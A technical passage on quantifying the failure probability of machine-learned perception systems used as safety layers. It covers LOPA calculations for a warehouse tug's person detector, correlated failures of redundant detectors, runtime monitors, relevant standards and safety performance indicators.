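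Test driving alone could not show this, because 95% confidence would take about 20 million hours without a severe injury (3 divided by the rate, as for the tug). In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues review ways to reduce the driving needed under the automotive standard ISO 21448. They find that every approach has gaps and that none can fully replace road tests.

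BMW's answer is to break the problem into scenarios and parts. In one scenario, the car in front steers round a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours. If the system does not react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. With a budget of one death in a billion hours for this scenario, the highest acceptable probability of failure, p, comes from a calculation much like a row of a LOPA:

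0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1 = 0.000000001, so p = 0.0000005

Demonstrating that directly would take about two million successful trials, even using the average instead of the 95% limit. The design therefore has three separate channels, using radar, a camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the car brakes if any two detect the obstacle. In an example with 1,000 encounters, the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Their estimated PFDs are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. (A later example in the paper prints these ten times too small.) If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is:

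p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011

Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 successes to reach that figure, so the design needs a hundredth of the data. This saving depends on the channels being independent, and the result is still 22 times the 0.0000005 that the scenario allows. Each channel would need roughly 2,450 encounters without a miss to meet that limit.

The full method replaces this multiplication with a simulation that draws random combinations of speed, position, detection distance and other variables. For the blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a severe injury rate of about 0.0000011 an hour, more than seven times the limit for the whole system. In the analysis, most of the risk came from the car's speed. The engineers in the example reduced it without having to improve a neural network, by limiting how much faster the car may go than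 traffic in the next lane. Similarly, the tug's owners can slow it down near the ends of the racking.

BMW's redundant channels received credit in the risk calculation, but each still had to satisfy the original development requirements. The automotive standard ISO 26262 lets a team lower the integrity level of separate channels only if each meets the original safety requirement by itself, and a channel that sometimes misses an obstacle does not meet it.

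The car's approval is evidence that a regulator found the overall case acceptable, but it is weaker evidence for any particular PFD because the published paper does not contain the data the regulator saw.

### Disagreement over trains

Even when engineers can measure a detector's failures, they may disagree on how many are acceptable. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) compares the targets proposed for systems that look for people and obstacles on the track.

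One analysis assigned automated driving functions integrity levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand (PFD) appropriate. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure, while the least demanding PFD in SIL 3 takes 2,995.

Using a human driver as the standard widens the range further. A simple assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets. But a recent study found that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, so matching their performance would be a much less demanding target.

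Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what people count as a demand. A train may need a kilometre to stop, so a driver can see an obstacle promptly and still hit it. The driver therefore fails often if a demand means "an obstacle is on the track", but may do well if it means "an obstacle is visible early enough to stop". A 1% failure target could be easy or impossible depending on the definition, so a project should define a demand before setting the target. Existing driverless metros are of limited use as a comparison because they run on protected tracks.

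### What the standards allow

No general standard specifies what PFD a learned component with a given test score may be credited with as a protection layer. ISO/IEC note that the mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid its use. Thomas and Conrad find no universally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry.

TR 5469 leaves room for case-by-case credit. Besides the usage levels, it sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, so a very simple learned function could in principle earn credit on the same terms as other software. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the necessary properties and methods for achieving them. Class III covers technology for which engineers cannot identify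 these. Engineers would need a good argument to place an image-recognition network like the tug's in Class II. The class and usage level together indicate how cautious to be, but they do not translate into a PFD or a SIL. The document is also guidance, as the certification company Nemko points out, and contains no mandatory requirements.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, that will set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, Part 1 will cover AI within a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Engineers will have to use Part 1 alongside the functional safety standards for their industry. Part 2 will give guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. The listing for Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, shows a committee draft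 whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The draft can still change, so a supplier cannot yet claim to meet a finished version.

Part of the difficulty is that a SIL also sets rules for development, because engineers have no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI, does not yet vary its methods by integrity level. Six hundred successful encounters might therefore support a PFD of 0.005 for the tug's detector without making it a SIL 2 device. Thomas and Conrad expect that good practice applied to the learned component alone will reach only the lowest integrity levels, and that higher levels will need other components to check it or back it up.

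European machinery law allows learned safety components but can require an independent body to assess them. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) work through the example of a person detector under the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*. If the detector is a safety component and keeps learning in use, it needs independent assessment. A fixed model may still need it if no harmonised standard (one that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) covers the detector. An AI safety component that needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on data, documentation and human oversight. Treating the detector as a protection layer therefore has legal consequences as well as changing the risk calculation.

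A cautious assessor might borrow HSE's rule for fuel depots, which allows no PFD below 0.1 for equipment that does not conform to the process industry's standard. With a miss rate of 0.1 for the detector, the tug would strike people 0.00015 times a year, over its target of 0.0001. The warehouse could argue that 598 successful tests justify a lower miss rate, or it could put up railings that halve the number of close crossings, cutting the strike rate to 0.000075 a year. With the railings, the detector would need only 29 successful encounters to support the miss rate of 0.1, provided that they included people stepping out from behind the racking.

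## Adding safeguards around a learned component and testing whether they fail together

A learned detector can justify only modest credit by itself, so the warehouse's operators will probably want another safeguard to catch the people it misses. The LOPA table must include the chance that each added safeguard fails when the detector has just missed someone. Suppliers usually quote how often a device fails overall, which can be a much smaller number.

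### Five kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | What it senses | What it does | How it fails | What it may share with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional stop, such as the laser scanner | Distance to any object at beam height | Brakes within a fixed distance | Breaks down, or the beam passes over somebody lying down | Main brakes, power, dust |
| Speed or area limit | Wheel speed and position | Keeps the tug slow or out of an area | Wrong map, altered setting, people where nobody expected them | Navigation that uses the same camera |
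| Runtime monitor | Light, image quality, or how far an image differs from the training images | Slows or stops the tug when the detector is likely to be unreliable | Ordinary-looking scenes that the detector gets wrong | Camera, computer, training images |
| Second learned detector | The same images or another sensor's | Brakes for people | Unusual people and poor conditions | Camera, training images, labelling mistakes |
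| Human supervisor | Video or a direct view | Presses a stop button | Inattention, or too little time | Camera, video link, the detector's own output |

A speed limit takes effect before anybody is in danger, so it rarely needs its own column in the table. Its benefit already appears as fewer close crossings or a lower miss rate.

A runtime monitor cannot find the person the first detector missed, so it helps only if the miss comes with some warning sign, such as poor light. A second detector can find the person, but of the five safeguards it is the most likely to share the first detector's weaknesses.

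Car makers face the same choice. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) previews an industry working group's comparison of designs for highly automated cars. The group preferred designs with three parts: a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that can reject what the doer proposes, and a fallback that takes over. According to the preview, a key difficulty in building such a car is making the parts sufficiently independent. The group later studied how to argue that they are.

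### The chance that both miss

The rule that applied to dust on the camera and scanner applies to two detectors as well:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

As first analysed, without the walkway or radio tags, the tug would strike somebody 0.001 times a year, against a target of 0.0001. The warehouse adds a second learned detector with a miss rate of 0.1. The figures are illustrative, and the scanner is assumed to fail independently of both detectors.

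| Chance that the second detector misses somebody the first missed | Strikes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.001 |

If the detectors are independent, the tug just meets its target. If the second misses half the people the first misses, the tug strikes people five times as often as the target allows. The second detector's overall miss rate can be 0.1 in both cases, because a detector that misses half of the people the first misses and 9.6% of everyone else still has an overall miss rate of 0.1.

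Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why such overlap is likely. They were writing about separately developed computer programs, but the reasoning carries over to detectors. Some situations are harder than others, and what is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the next. Let θ be the miss rate in a particular situation. Across all situations, weighted by how often they occur:

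P(one detector misses) = mean of θ

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Since a variance cannot be negative, the probability that two detectors of this kind both miss is at least the product of their individual miss rates. It equals that product only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose 5% of crossings happen in the dark, where a detector misses 19% of people, and that it misses 0.05% of people otherwise:

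one misses: 0.05 × 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.009975

both miss: 0.05 × 0.19² + 0.95 × 0.0005² = 0.001805

The product of the two miss rates is 0.0000995, but the detectors miss together about 18 times as often as that. When the first misses somebody, the second also misses them 18% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if the failures were independent.

Better training may not make the detectors' misses more independent. If the developers eliminated every miss in good light, the ratio would rise to 20, which is one divided by the share of dark crossings. If only 1% of crossings were dark, it would be 100. Both detectors would miss fewer people, but a larger share of the remaining misses would coincide.

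The model is also optimistic in treating the two detectors as independent within each situation. Detectors trained on the same mislabelled pictures could miss the same people in the dark.

Two different kinds of sensor can miss the same person less often than they would if their failures were independent, because they can struggle in different situations. Their joint miss rate is the mean of θ₁ × θ₂ across situations, where θ₁ and θ₂ are their miss rates in each situation. Suppose a thermal camera misses 0.1% of people in the dark and 1.05% otherwise. Its overall miss rate is about 0.01, like the ordinary detector's, but the two together would miss only about 0.0000145 of people, a seventh of the rate expected if they failed independently. The warehouse should therefore choose a second sensor that works well where the first is weak, even if its overall miss rate is no lower.

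### Evidence that errors coincide

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but 1,255 cases caused more than one version to fail, far more than expected if the versions failed independently. As many as eight failed on the same case. Students working separately had made mistakes in the same difficult places. The experiment did not measure how much the failures of two neural networks overlap, but it undermines the argument that separate development is enough to make failures independent.

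*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) measured how a learned perception network's errors cluster when it classifies the same object repeatedly. The researchers used series of photographs taken as a car approached German traffic signs, and added rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects in realistic combinations. The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the first ten images had an error rate of 3.69%.

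If errors at that rate had been independent, the vote would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time, because at least five of the ten images would have to be wrong. The vote was actually wrong more than sixty times as often. Successive images can share a cause of error, such as a dirty lens that affects all ten. Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, as a LOPA multiplies PFDs, and found the result highly overconfident.

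The result supports counting the tug's misses by person rather than by image. It is weaker evidence about two different detectors. If they used one camera, the same dirt and haze would affect both, but each might also make errors of its own. Newer networks may make fewer errors than this one did, though the arithmetic above is no reason to expect the remaining errors to be more independent.

A sample claim in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard (2021), shows how easily a safety case can assume that failures are independent. Two camera-based detectors each find 85% of vehicles, and the claim is that both miss a vehicle 2% of the time, which is roughly 0.15 × 0.15. Bloomfield and colleagues do ask for test results showing that the failures are independent. Without such results, the figure could be anything up to 15%.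 It would be 7.5% if the second detector missed half of the vehicles that the first missed.

### Adelard's monitor template

The same report contains a template for arguing that a monitor makes a learned sensor safe enough to use. Its three main claims cover the sensor, the guards that check it, and the recovery action taken when a guard finds a problem. The argument must also justify the claim that these three together give the required safety, which involves most of the difficult reasoning.

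The template has three types of guard:

- An environment guard looks for conditions in which the sensor is known to perform badly. On the tug, it could be a light meter.
- A health guard looks for signs of trouble inside the learned component. One method changes the image slightly and checks whether the answer changes.
- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against limits. On the tug, it could react when a detected person vanishes from the middle of the picture.

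Bloomfield and colleagues warn that these methods are not interchangeable. Changing the image slightly, for example, may work poorly as an environment guard, because a network can give the same wrong answer to every version of an unfamiliar scene. Another method trains the network to output a confidence score, but the score is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and repeat the work whenever the model changes.

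In the template, conventional software carries out the recovery action, which may be to correct the machine's course, slow it down, or pause or abandon the task. Bloomfield and colleagues also keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor does and a learned guard might be impossible to verify.

Before these safeguards can work, the designer has to find an operating region that is both safe and useful, with boundaries a guard can detect in time. A behaviour guard will not detect a wrong output that stays within the guard's limits.

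The warehouse with 5% dark crossings shows how much a simple guard can achieve. Suppose a light meter stops the tug in the dark and fails to do so 1 time in 100. The share of people the tug's detector misses while the tug is moving is then:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.00057

Adding a second detector of the same kind left 0.0018, about three times as much as adding the light meter. With the meter, the tug stands still in the dark, although the warehouse could buy brighter lamps. The meter works because somebody already knew that darkness was the problem, and it would not help if someone wore an unfamiliar uniform.

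In workshops that Bloomfield and colleagues held to find defeaters, participants raised common causes of failure as one reason to doubt a monitor. The monitor and the component it checks might both depend on GPS, or both perform poorly in the same situations. The suggested remedies are to use different types of input data, to run the monitor on a different computer, or to accept a stated degree of dependence and include it in the confidence assessment. The last option is the most honest when the two plainly share something, but someone still has to estimate the degree of dependence.

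*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a more recent monitor that estimates how far to trust a network at a given moment. It combines measurements of light, rain, fog and other surrounding conditions with what is known about the network's data and testing. In the paper's example, a self-parking car has an emergency brake that acts when the object detector finds an obstacle, so the brake cannot be a layer of protection against an obstacle the detector misses. A monitor with its own light and weather sensors could be such a layer if it also had authority to stop the car.

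This kind of monitor also needs checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance learned some of the car's operating limits from simulations, and two of the printed rules contradict each other. In otherwise identical conditions, one rule puts any car travelling above 43.79 kilometres an hour outside its limits, while the other puts a car travelling above 56.64 within them if there is little rain.

### LOPAAS and its layers

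LOPAAS, the Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems, sounds like a version of LOPA for driverless machines. Two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, ran the project with the University of York from 2021 to 2024. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021) announced a budget of 3 million euros and a long-term goal of enabling vehicles to drive faster and less hesitantly by assessing risk more accurately.

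One of its tools was the uncertainty wrapper, which Fraunhofer IESE had developed earlier. A wrapper surrounds a learned model and attaches an uncertainty to each answer:

1. Engineers list factors that affect the input, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to sort inputs into groups with similar error rates.
3. Engineers run the model on data it has not seen and count its errors in each group.
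4. They calculate an upper limit for each group's error rate at a chosen confidence.
5. In use, the wrapper finds the group for the current input and reports that group's limit.

A separate part estimates whether the model is being used outside its intended scope, for example by checking whether a car whose model was trained on German signs is still in Germany.

The traffic sign experiment, which LOPAAS partly funded, tested a version of the wrapper that also uses earlier answers about the same sign. In 65.9% of cases, it could report an uncertainty of 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. Its estimates were also better calibrated than those produced by multiplying the uncertainties of successive images. But Groß and colleagues kept every test image within the intended scope and left out the part of the wrapper that checks whether images are in scope. The experiment therefore shows that a wrapper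 can detect known kinds of poor image, but not how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

The project's other main idea was dynamic risk management, in which a machine estimates the risk of its current situation instead of always assuming the worst case. Fraunhofer describes a project with Hitachi that applied this to mobile robots working among people in warehouses. A vehicle can use a person's current task, or how people have moved there before, to estimate how likely that person is to step into its path, and brake early only when necessary. The project leader, Rasmus Adler, said the approach worked very well in simple environments like warehouses, but Fraunhofer's account gives no test figures to support this. He also said Hitachi planned to use the approach on driverless forklifts.

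On the tug, such a prediction could fail together with the detector. A delivery driver who wanders into an aisle doesn't behave like the staff whose movements the system has recorded, and may not be dressed like the people in the training images. The tug would then be less likely to slow down in advance for the driver and also less likely to detect them.

In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), Fraunhofer researchers Groß, Adler and colleagues had already compared ways to act on uncertainty. They simulated a lorry that followed another and estimated how slippery the road was. On a slippery road the leading lorry cannot stop as sharply, so the follower can drive closer. The simplest design replaced any estimate that was too uncertain with the worst case. The most flexible one chose a margin from the full range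 of possible values and varied the acceptable uncertainty with the situation. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, this cut the average safe gap from 14.7 metres to 10.4.

These results depend on assumed weather, friction and error distributions, and the researchers left open the question of dependence between uncertainties. They also accepted ten times as much uncertainty when a driver was supervising, which in LOPA terms credits the driver with a PFD of 0.1. A lorry at motorway speed covers 10.4 metres in about half a second, so a gap of that length makes the credit hard to justify.

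A monitor that adjusts to the situation may depend on the perception it is supposed to check. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes this as circular, because assurance then requires quantities that come from perception, which itself needs assurance. If the tug tolerated more uncertainty whenever its camera showed an empty aisle, failing to detect a person would also loosen the check.

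The LOPAAS layers do not all clearly qualify as layers in the LOPA sense. An uncertainty wrapper only produces a number, so it cannot prevent an accident by itself. If it were connected to a brake, it could become part of a layer, provided that layer passed HSE's tests of effectiveness, independence and auditability. Dynamic risk management helps decide how the machine drives, so its mistakes are more likely to create demands on the safeguards than to be caught by them.

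*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest match, a design in which several channels supervise a learned component. Safety depends mainly on the last channel, which is simple and conventional. The more sophisticated outer channels should work well enough that it is never needed. An analyst could give the last channel a PFD and enter it in a LOPA table, much like the tug's scanner. The outer channels would mainly reduce how often the last channel has to act.

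Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) reports that the project's results fed into ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in AI. This shows influence on standards but does not supply the failure probabilities that a LOPA needs.

### One attack on two layers

Two safeguards with different sensors and software can still fail together if an attacker can reach both through the same network. *Cyber LOPA* works out the effect for a chemical reactor whose control system and safety system exchange data. An attacker who takes over the control system can use that link to reach the safety system, which trusts messages from the control system.

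In the example, an attacker has a 0.033 chance of compromising the control system directly and a 0.003 chance of compromising the safety system directly. An attacker who has compromised the control system has a 0.0426 chance of getting from there into the safety system, and the chance in the other direction is 0.2813. With these figures, the paper's formula gives a chance of about 0.0023 that both systems are compromised. If the systems were independent, with the same overall chances of compromise, that figure would be about 0.00015, so the link makes a joint failure about 16 times as likely as independence would imply.

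An ordinary LOPA of the reactor requires a safety system with a risk reduction factor of 113. Including the attacks raises the required factor to about 500. This assumes that the direct attack on the safety system has a probability of 0.003. Above roughly 0.007, attacks alone would use up the whole target frequency, and no hardware would be reliable enough. Nobody has records of attacks comparable to the failure records for valves. The probabilities come partly from the researchers' judgement after trying to break into a test system, and the researchers present the case as an illustration.

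The warehouse's two detectors would be similarly linked if they received software updates from the same server. A malicious or faulty update could disable both on the same night. The scanner does not share this risk if it has no network connection and nobody can change its settings without a key.

### People as layers

A human supervisor is an attractive addition to a learned component because a person can recognise situations that no engineer anticipated. As with the haul truck's remote stop, the difficulty is having enough time to react. If somebody comes into view 5 metres ahead and the tug needs 1.5 metres to stop, the supervisor has about 2.3 seconds to notice, decide and press the button. Schneider and colleagues note a related problem in cars that let the driver look away, where drivers may need longer to regain awareness of the road than current perception systems can give them. They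 think it cleaner to take the driver out of the loop altogether.

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, used LOPA to study people and AI working together on a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could burst under too much pressure. Despite the wording, the AI in this study consists of conventional control and shutdown systems. The study does not cover learned controllers, but it does show what can happen when an analyst treats each human action as a separate layer. The analysis assumes that something is always going wrong and gives the following credit:

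| Layer | PFD |
|---|---|
| Control system | 0.01 |
| Operator responds to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.01 |
| Operator shuts the plant down manually | 0.01 |

Multiplying these gives an accident probability of one in ten million. Wen then built a Bayesian network that included causes of human error, such as fatigue and time pressure, and causes of equipment failure. It gave a probability of 0.0000076 at best and 0.00011 at worst, which are 76 and 1,100 times the LOPA result.

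The gap comes partly from dependence and partly from the Bayesian network's different failure data, which gave sensors, for example, at least a 10% chance of failure. But the LOPA has two faults. It counts the operator as two separate safeguards, although someone who has misunderstood the alarm may not see any need to shut the plant down. It also takes its 0.01 failure probability for manual shutdown from a figure for a trained person under no stress, which is unlikely to fit someone facing an imminent explosion. Leaving manual shutdown out of the LOPA gives 0.00001, which falls within the Bayesian network's range.

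The supervisor's display can also affect how independent they are of the detector. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) models people and AI doing a desk-based safety analysis together. Reading the AI's analysis first can narrow what people think to look for and where they direct their attention. In the model, both effects disappear if people complete their own analysis before seeing the AI's. Live supervision is a different task, but the same thing could plausibly happen if the tug's video shows a box around each person the detector has found, because a person without a box would be easier to overlook. Plain video would make the supervisor more independent of the detector, though both would still rely on the same camera.

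A supervisor therefore deserves no credit as a safeguard when somebody steps out a few metres ahead of the tug. The supervisor might deserve some credit for a slower problem, such as the tug leaving its route, if there is a clear alarm and enough time to respond.

### Testing for joint failures

To find out whether two detectors fail together, testers have to run both on the same encounters and record each encounter's two results as a pair. Here is an illustrative trial with 3,000 people.

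| | Second detector finds the person | Second detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| First detector finds the person | 2,685 | 285 |
| First detector misses the person | 15 | 15 |

The first detector misses 30 people, or 1 in 100, and the second misses 300, or 1 in 10. If their misses were independent, about 3 people would be missed by both. The actual number is 15, so the second detector misses half of the people the first one misses.

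Such trials have to be long. To show with 95% confidence that the second detector misses at most 1 in 10 of the people the first misses, the second must find all of 29 such people. The first detector misses only 1 person in 100, so collecting 29 misses takes about 2,900 encounters. Testing the pair as a single device, to show that they both miss the same person at most once in 1,000 encounters, takes 2,995. Testing the detectors separately takes only 299 encounters for the first and 29 for the second, or 328 in all. Multiplying the separate results therefore saves about 2,600 encounters, but it assumes that the second detector does no worse on people the first misses than on others, which the longer trial would have checked.

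Replaying recorded encounters, as BMW does, can reduce the work. The team can save every sensor's recording of the encounters the first detector misses, and run any candidate for the second detector on those recordings. It can also stage more encounters in the dark, in low sun or with people crouching, then weight the results by how often those conditions occur. Staging encounters finds shared weaknesses quickly, but only in conditions the team thought to include.

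Shared equipment needs a different test, in which engineers can coat both sensor windows with the same dust, cut a power supply, disconnect the network or install a deliberately faulty update on a test machine. If one of these faults disables two safeguards, the safeguards are not independent, even if they did well in the trial with people. The analyst then needs to know how often that fault occurs, which the test does not measure.

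As with the tag stop, the figure in the tug's table is for people whom both earlier safeguards, the first detector and the scanner, have failed to protect. Those cases are too rare for any practical trial to produce enough of them, so the team has to look for situations in which all three safeguards might fail together, such as a person lying on the floor, and stage them.

If the best evidence is that the second detector misses half of what the first misses, adding it halves the risk. That reduction may be worth having, and a fault tree could include it. But it is much less than the tenfold reduction that the process industry's draft standard required of a protection layer, so the second detector should get no credit in a simple LOPA.

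## Keeping the figures and the argument current in operation

Even a thorough joint test of two detectors covers only the people, clothing and lighting present during the weeks of testing, but the tug might then work in the warehouse for ten years.

### Which assumptions expire

The demand rate in a LOPA table can go out of date even if nobody modifies the tug, because more orders bring more people into the aisles. Operating conditions also change as lamps dim and a new contractor's staff arrive in unfamiliar uniforms. The protection layers deteriorate as brakes wear and people stop using their radio tags. The supplier may also replace the detector overnight with a retrained version.

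Some changes come from people trying to get more work done. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which operators relax a safeguard, see no accidents and then relax others. Suppose a supervisor raises the tug's top speed from 1.5 to 1.8 metres a second for a busy December. The detector now has to find people nearly 6 metres ahead instead of 5, by the earlier braking calculation. Probably nobody gets hurt in December, so the supervisor keeps the new speed.

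### An indicator for each claim

UL 4600 (*Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, third edition, 2023) requires developers to look for such changes with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a limit, attached to a claim in the safety case. Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, worked out this definition with Aaron Kane in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Their example is a camera that misses 1% of objects. That figure alone is not an SPI, because whether it is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors.

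The tug's indicators might look like this, with illustrative limits.

| Claim | Measurement | Limit | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G5: at most 10 close crossings a year | Close crossings in the tug's log | 15 in a year | Slow the tug and find out who is crossing |
| G6: the detector misses at most 1 person in 100 | Close crossings at which another safeguard had to stop the tug | Set from the number of crossings | Slow the tug and review the footage |
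| G12: staff keep the scanner in working order | Hours run with the scanner bypassed | 8 in a year | Park the tug until the scanner works |
| G16: at least 95 people in 100 wear a working tag | Weekly count in the aisle | 5 in 100 without one | Check tags at the door |
| C1: usual lights | Light meter | Below 100 lux | Stop the tug |
| G2: no important initiating event is missing | Near misses that fit no row of the LOPA table | One | Stop the tug and reopen the hazard study |

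The limit for G5 is above 10 to allow for chance. A tug with a true average of 10 close crossings a year would have more than 10 in about two years out of five, but more than 15 in only one year out of twenty. Even at 15 a year, the tug would still be just within its target.

A single tug cannot provide a useful count for G6 because, with 10 close crossings a year and a miss rate of 1 in 100, it should miss somebody only once in ten years. The company can pool the counts from many tugs, or it can measure something more frequent, such as how far away the detector first finds people during ordinary crossings. Koopman and Kane similarly argue that if a safety case allows one incident in 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not disprove it, and the operator has to look at the whole fleet's history.

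Counting misses is awkward because the detector doesn't record people it hasn't seen. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, suggests comparing redundant sensors and counting how often one disagrees with the others. On the tug, if the scanner triggers a stop when the detector has found nobody, the detector has probably missed a person, provided somebody has checked that the obstacle wasn't a pallet. This method doesn't count people missed by all the sensors, who are in the most danger.

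UL 4600 requires a safety case to use leading indicators that give some warning, such as near misses, as well as lagging indicators that appear after the harm, such as injuries. At the calculated rate of 0.00006 strikes a year for each tug, even a fleet of 50 would average only one strike about every 330 years.

### When a measurement crosses its limit

Under UL 4600's definition, a claim is false if its safety performance indicator goes beyond the set limit. But Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the limit, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all.

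Their argument pattern has three kinds of response: restrict how the machine operates, change the machine, or revise the safety case and its indicators. Restrictions range from lowering the speed to grounding the whole fleet. Lowering the tug's speed is a sensible first step because the supervisor can do it the same day, while finding the cause may take weeks.

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) explain that after searching for a cause, the team may only need to recalibrate an assumption or a limit, or it may have to restructure the argument. Their example is a driverless lorry that must recognise heavy snow because it is not designed to drive in it. If the lorry misses snowfall too often, the team might adjust the permitted miss rate, or it might have to change the sensors or restrict where the lorry drives.

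Adjusting the limit is easier, and a team under pressure will be tempted to do it. Raising a limit because the machine has exceeded it is practical drift, even when the change is documented. The warehouse should raise the limit only after entering the new figure in the LOPA table and confirming that the total still meets the target.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators to monitor how well the other indicators are working. One counts accidents missed by all the lower-level indicators. Another shows when an indicator crosses its limit again before the previous crossing has been fully investigated, which suggests that the safety team is falling behind. When they wrote, nobody had validated these indicators on a fleet.

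### From a LOPA row to a bow-tie diagram

An operator who has to watch many safeguards needs to see which accidents each one prevents. A bow-tie diagram puts the hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the lines between them. A LOPA row corresponds to one line from a cause to the hazardous event, and the right-hand side of the diagram adds what happens after the event.

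| Cause | Prevention barriers | Hazardous event | Mitigation barrier | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a person | Scanner, tag stop | Tug strikes a person | Rubber bumper | Severe injury, bruising |
| Main brakes fail at a close crossing | Tag stop | Tug strikes a person | Rubber bumper | Severe injury, bruising |

The bumper cannot receive credit in the tug's LOPA because it does not prevent a strike. If it turned 9 in 10 severe injuries into bruises, the tug would still strike people 0.00006 times a year but would cause severe injury only 0.000006 times a year. In *LOPA Is Obsolete! Move to Quantitative Bowtie Analysis*, Marszal (2022) argues that LOPA handles such safeguards badly because it considers one cause and one consequence at a time. He works for Kenexis, the consultancy whose course teaches LOPA. Adding up the LOPA rows, as Chambers does, already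 accounts for several causes, so the main gain from a bowtie is that it also covers several consequences.

The process industry mostly uses bow-ties without numbers. According to *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, their main purpose is to show the people who run and maintain a plant which barriers matter. They can also show "degradation factors", which weaken a barrier, and the controls that counter them. Dust on the scanner window is a degradation factor, and wiping the window every morning is a control. The wiping need not qualify as a protection layer, and a diagram that shows it as one gives false reassurance.

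Bow-ties also omit some things that a LOPA includes. CCPS and EI exclude circumstances such as wind direction from bow-ties, so their version would leave out the tug's conditional modifier, that the person fails to step clear. A shared cause is also easy to overlook because the diagram doesn't connect two barriers that rely on the same brakes.

### Denney and Pai's taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai add probabilities to a bow-tie and connect it to a GSN argument. Their example is a taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to track the runway's centreline, as in their earlier paper with Asaadi. The central event is the aircraft departing from the centreline by more than the permitted distance, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. Causes include a faulty controller and obscured runway markings. Four barriers, including a switch away from the neural network, are meant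 to keep the aircraft near the centreline. A fifth, emergency braking, acts after the aircraft has strayed.

Each indicator has a measurement, a limit and an exposure, such as failures in ten taxi operations. It is linked both to a cause or barrier in the bow-tie and to the corresponding claim in the argument. When measurements arrive, the analyst recalculates the barrier's "integrity", which is one minus its PFD:

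integrity = (successes in tests + successes in use) / (all tests + all uses)

In the example, the switch works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its integrity is 0.75. After deployment, the operators let the aircraft stray further before switching, to get more traffic through. The switch then fails to meet the original requirement in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The new integrity is (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or about 0.71. The analyst also raises the probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to about 0.067.

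Together these changes raise the probability of leaving the runway from 0.000016 to 0.000024. Both values fall in the category "low", but their ratio, 1.49, shows that the risk is growing. The operators then allow larger deviations and later emergency braking, which raises the probability to 0.00024. This is 15 times the starting value and over the approved limit, although no aircraft has left the runway.

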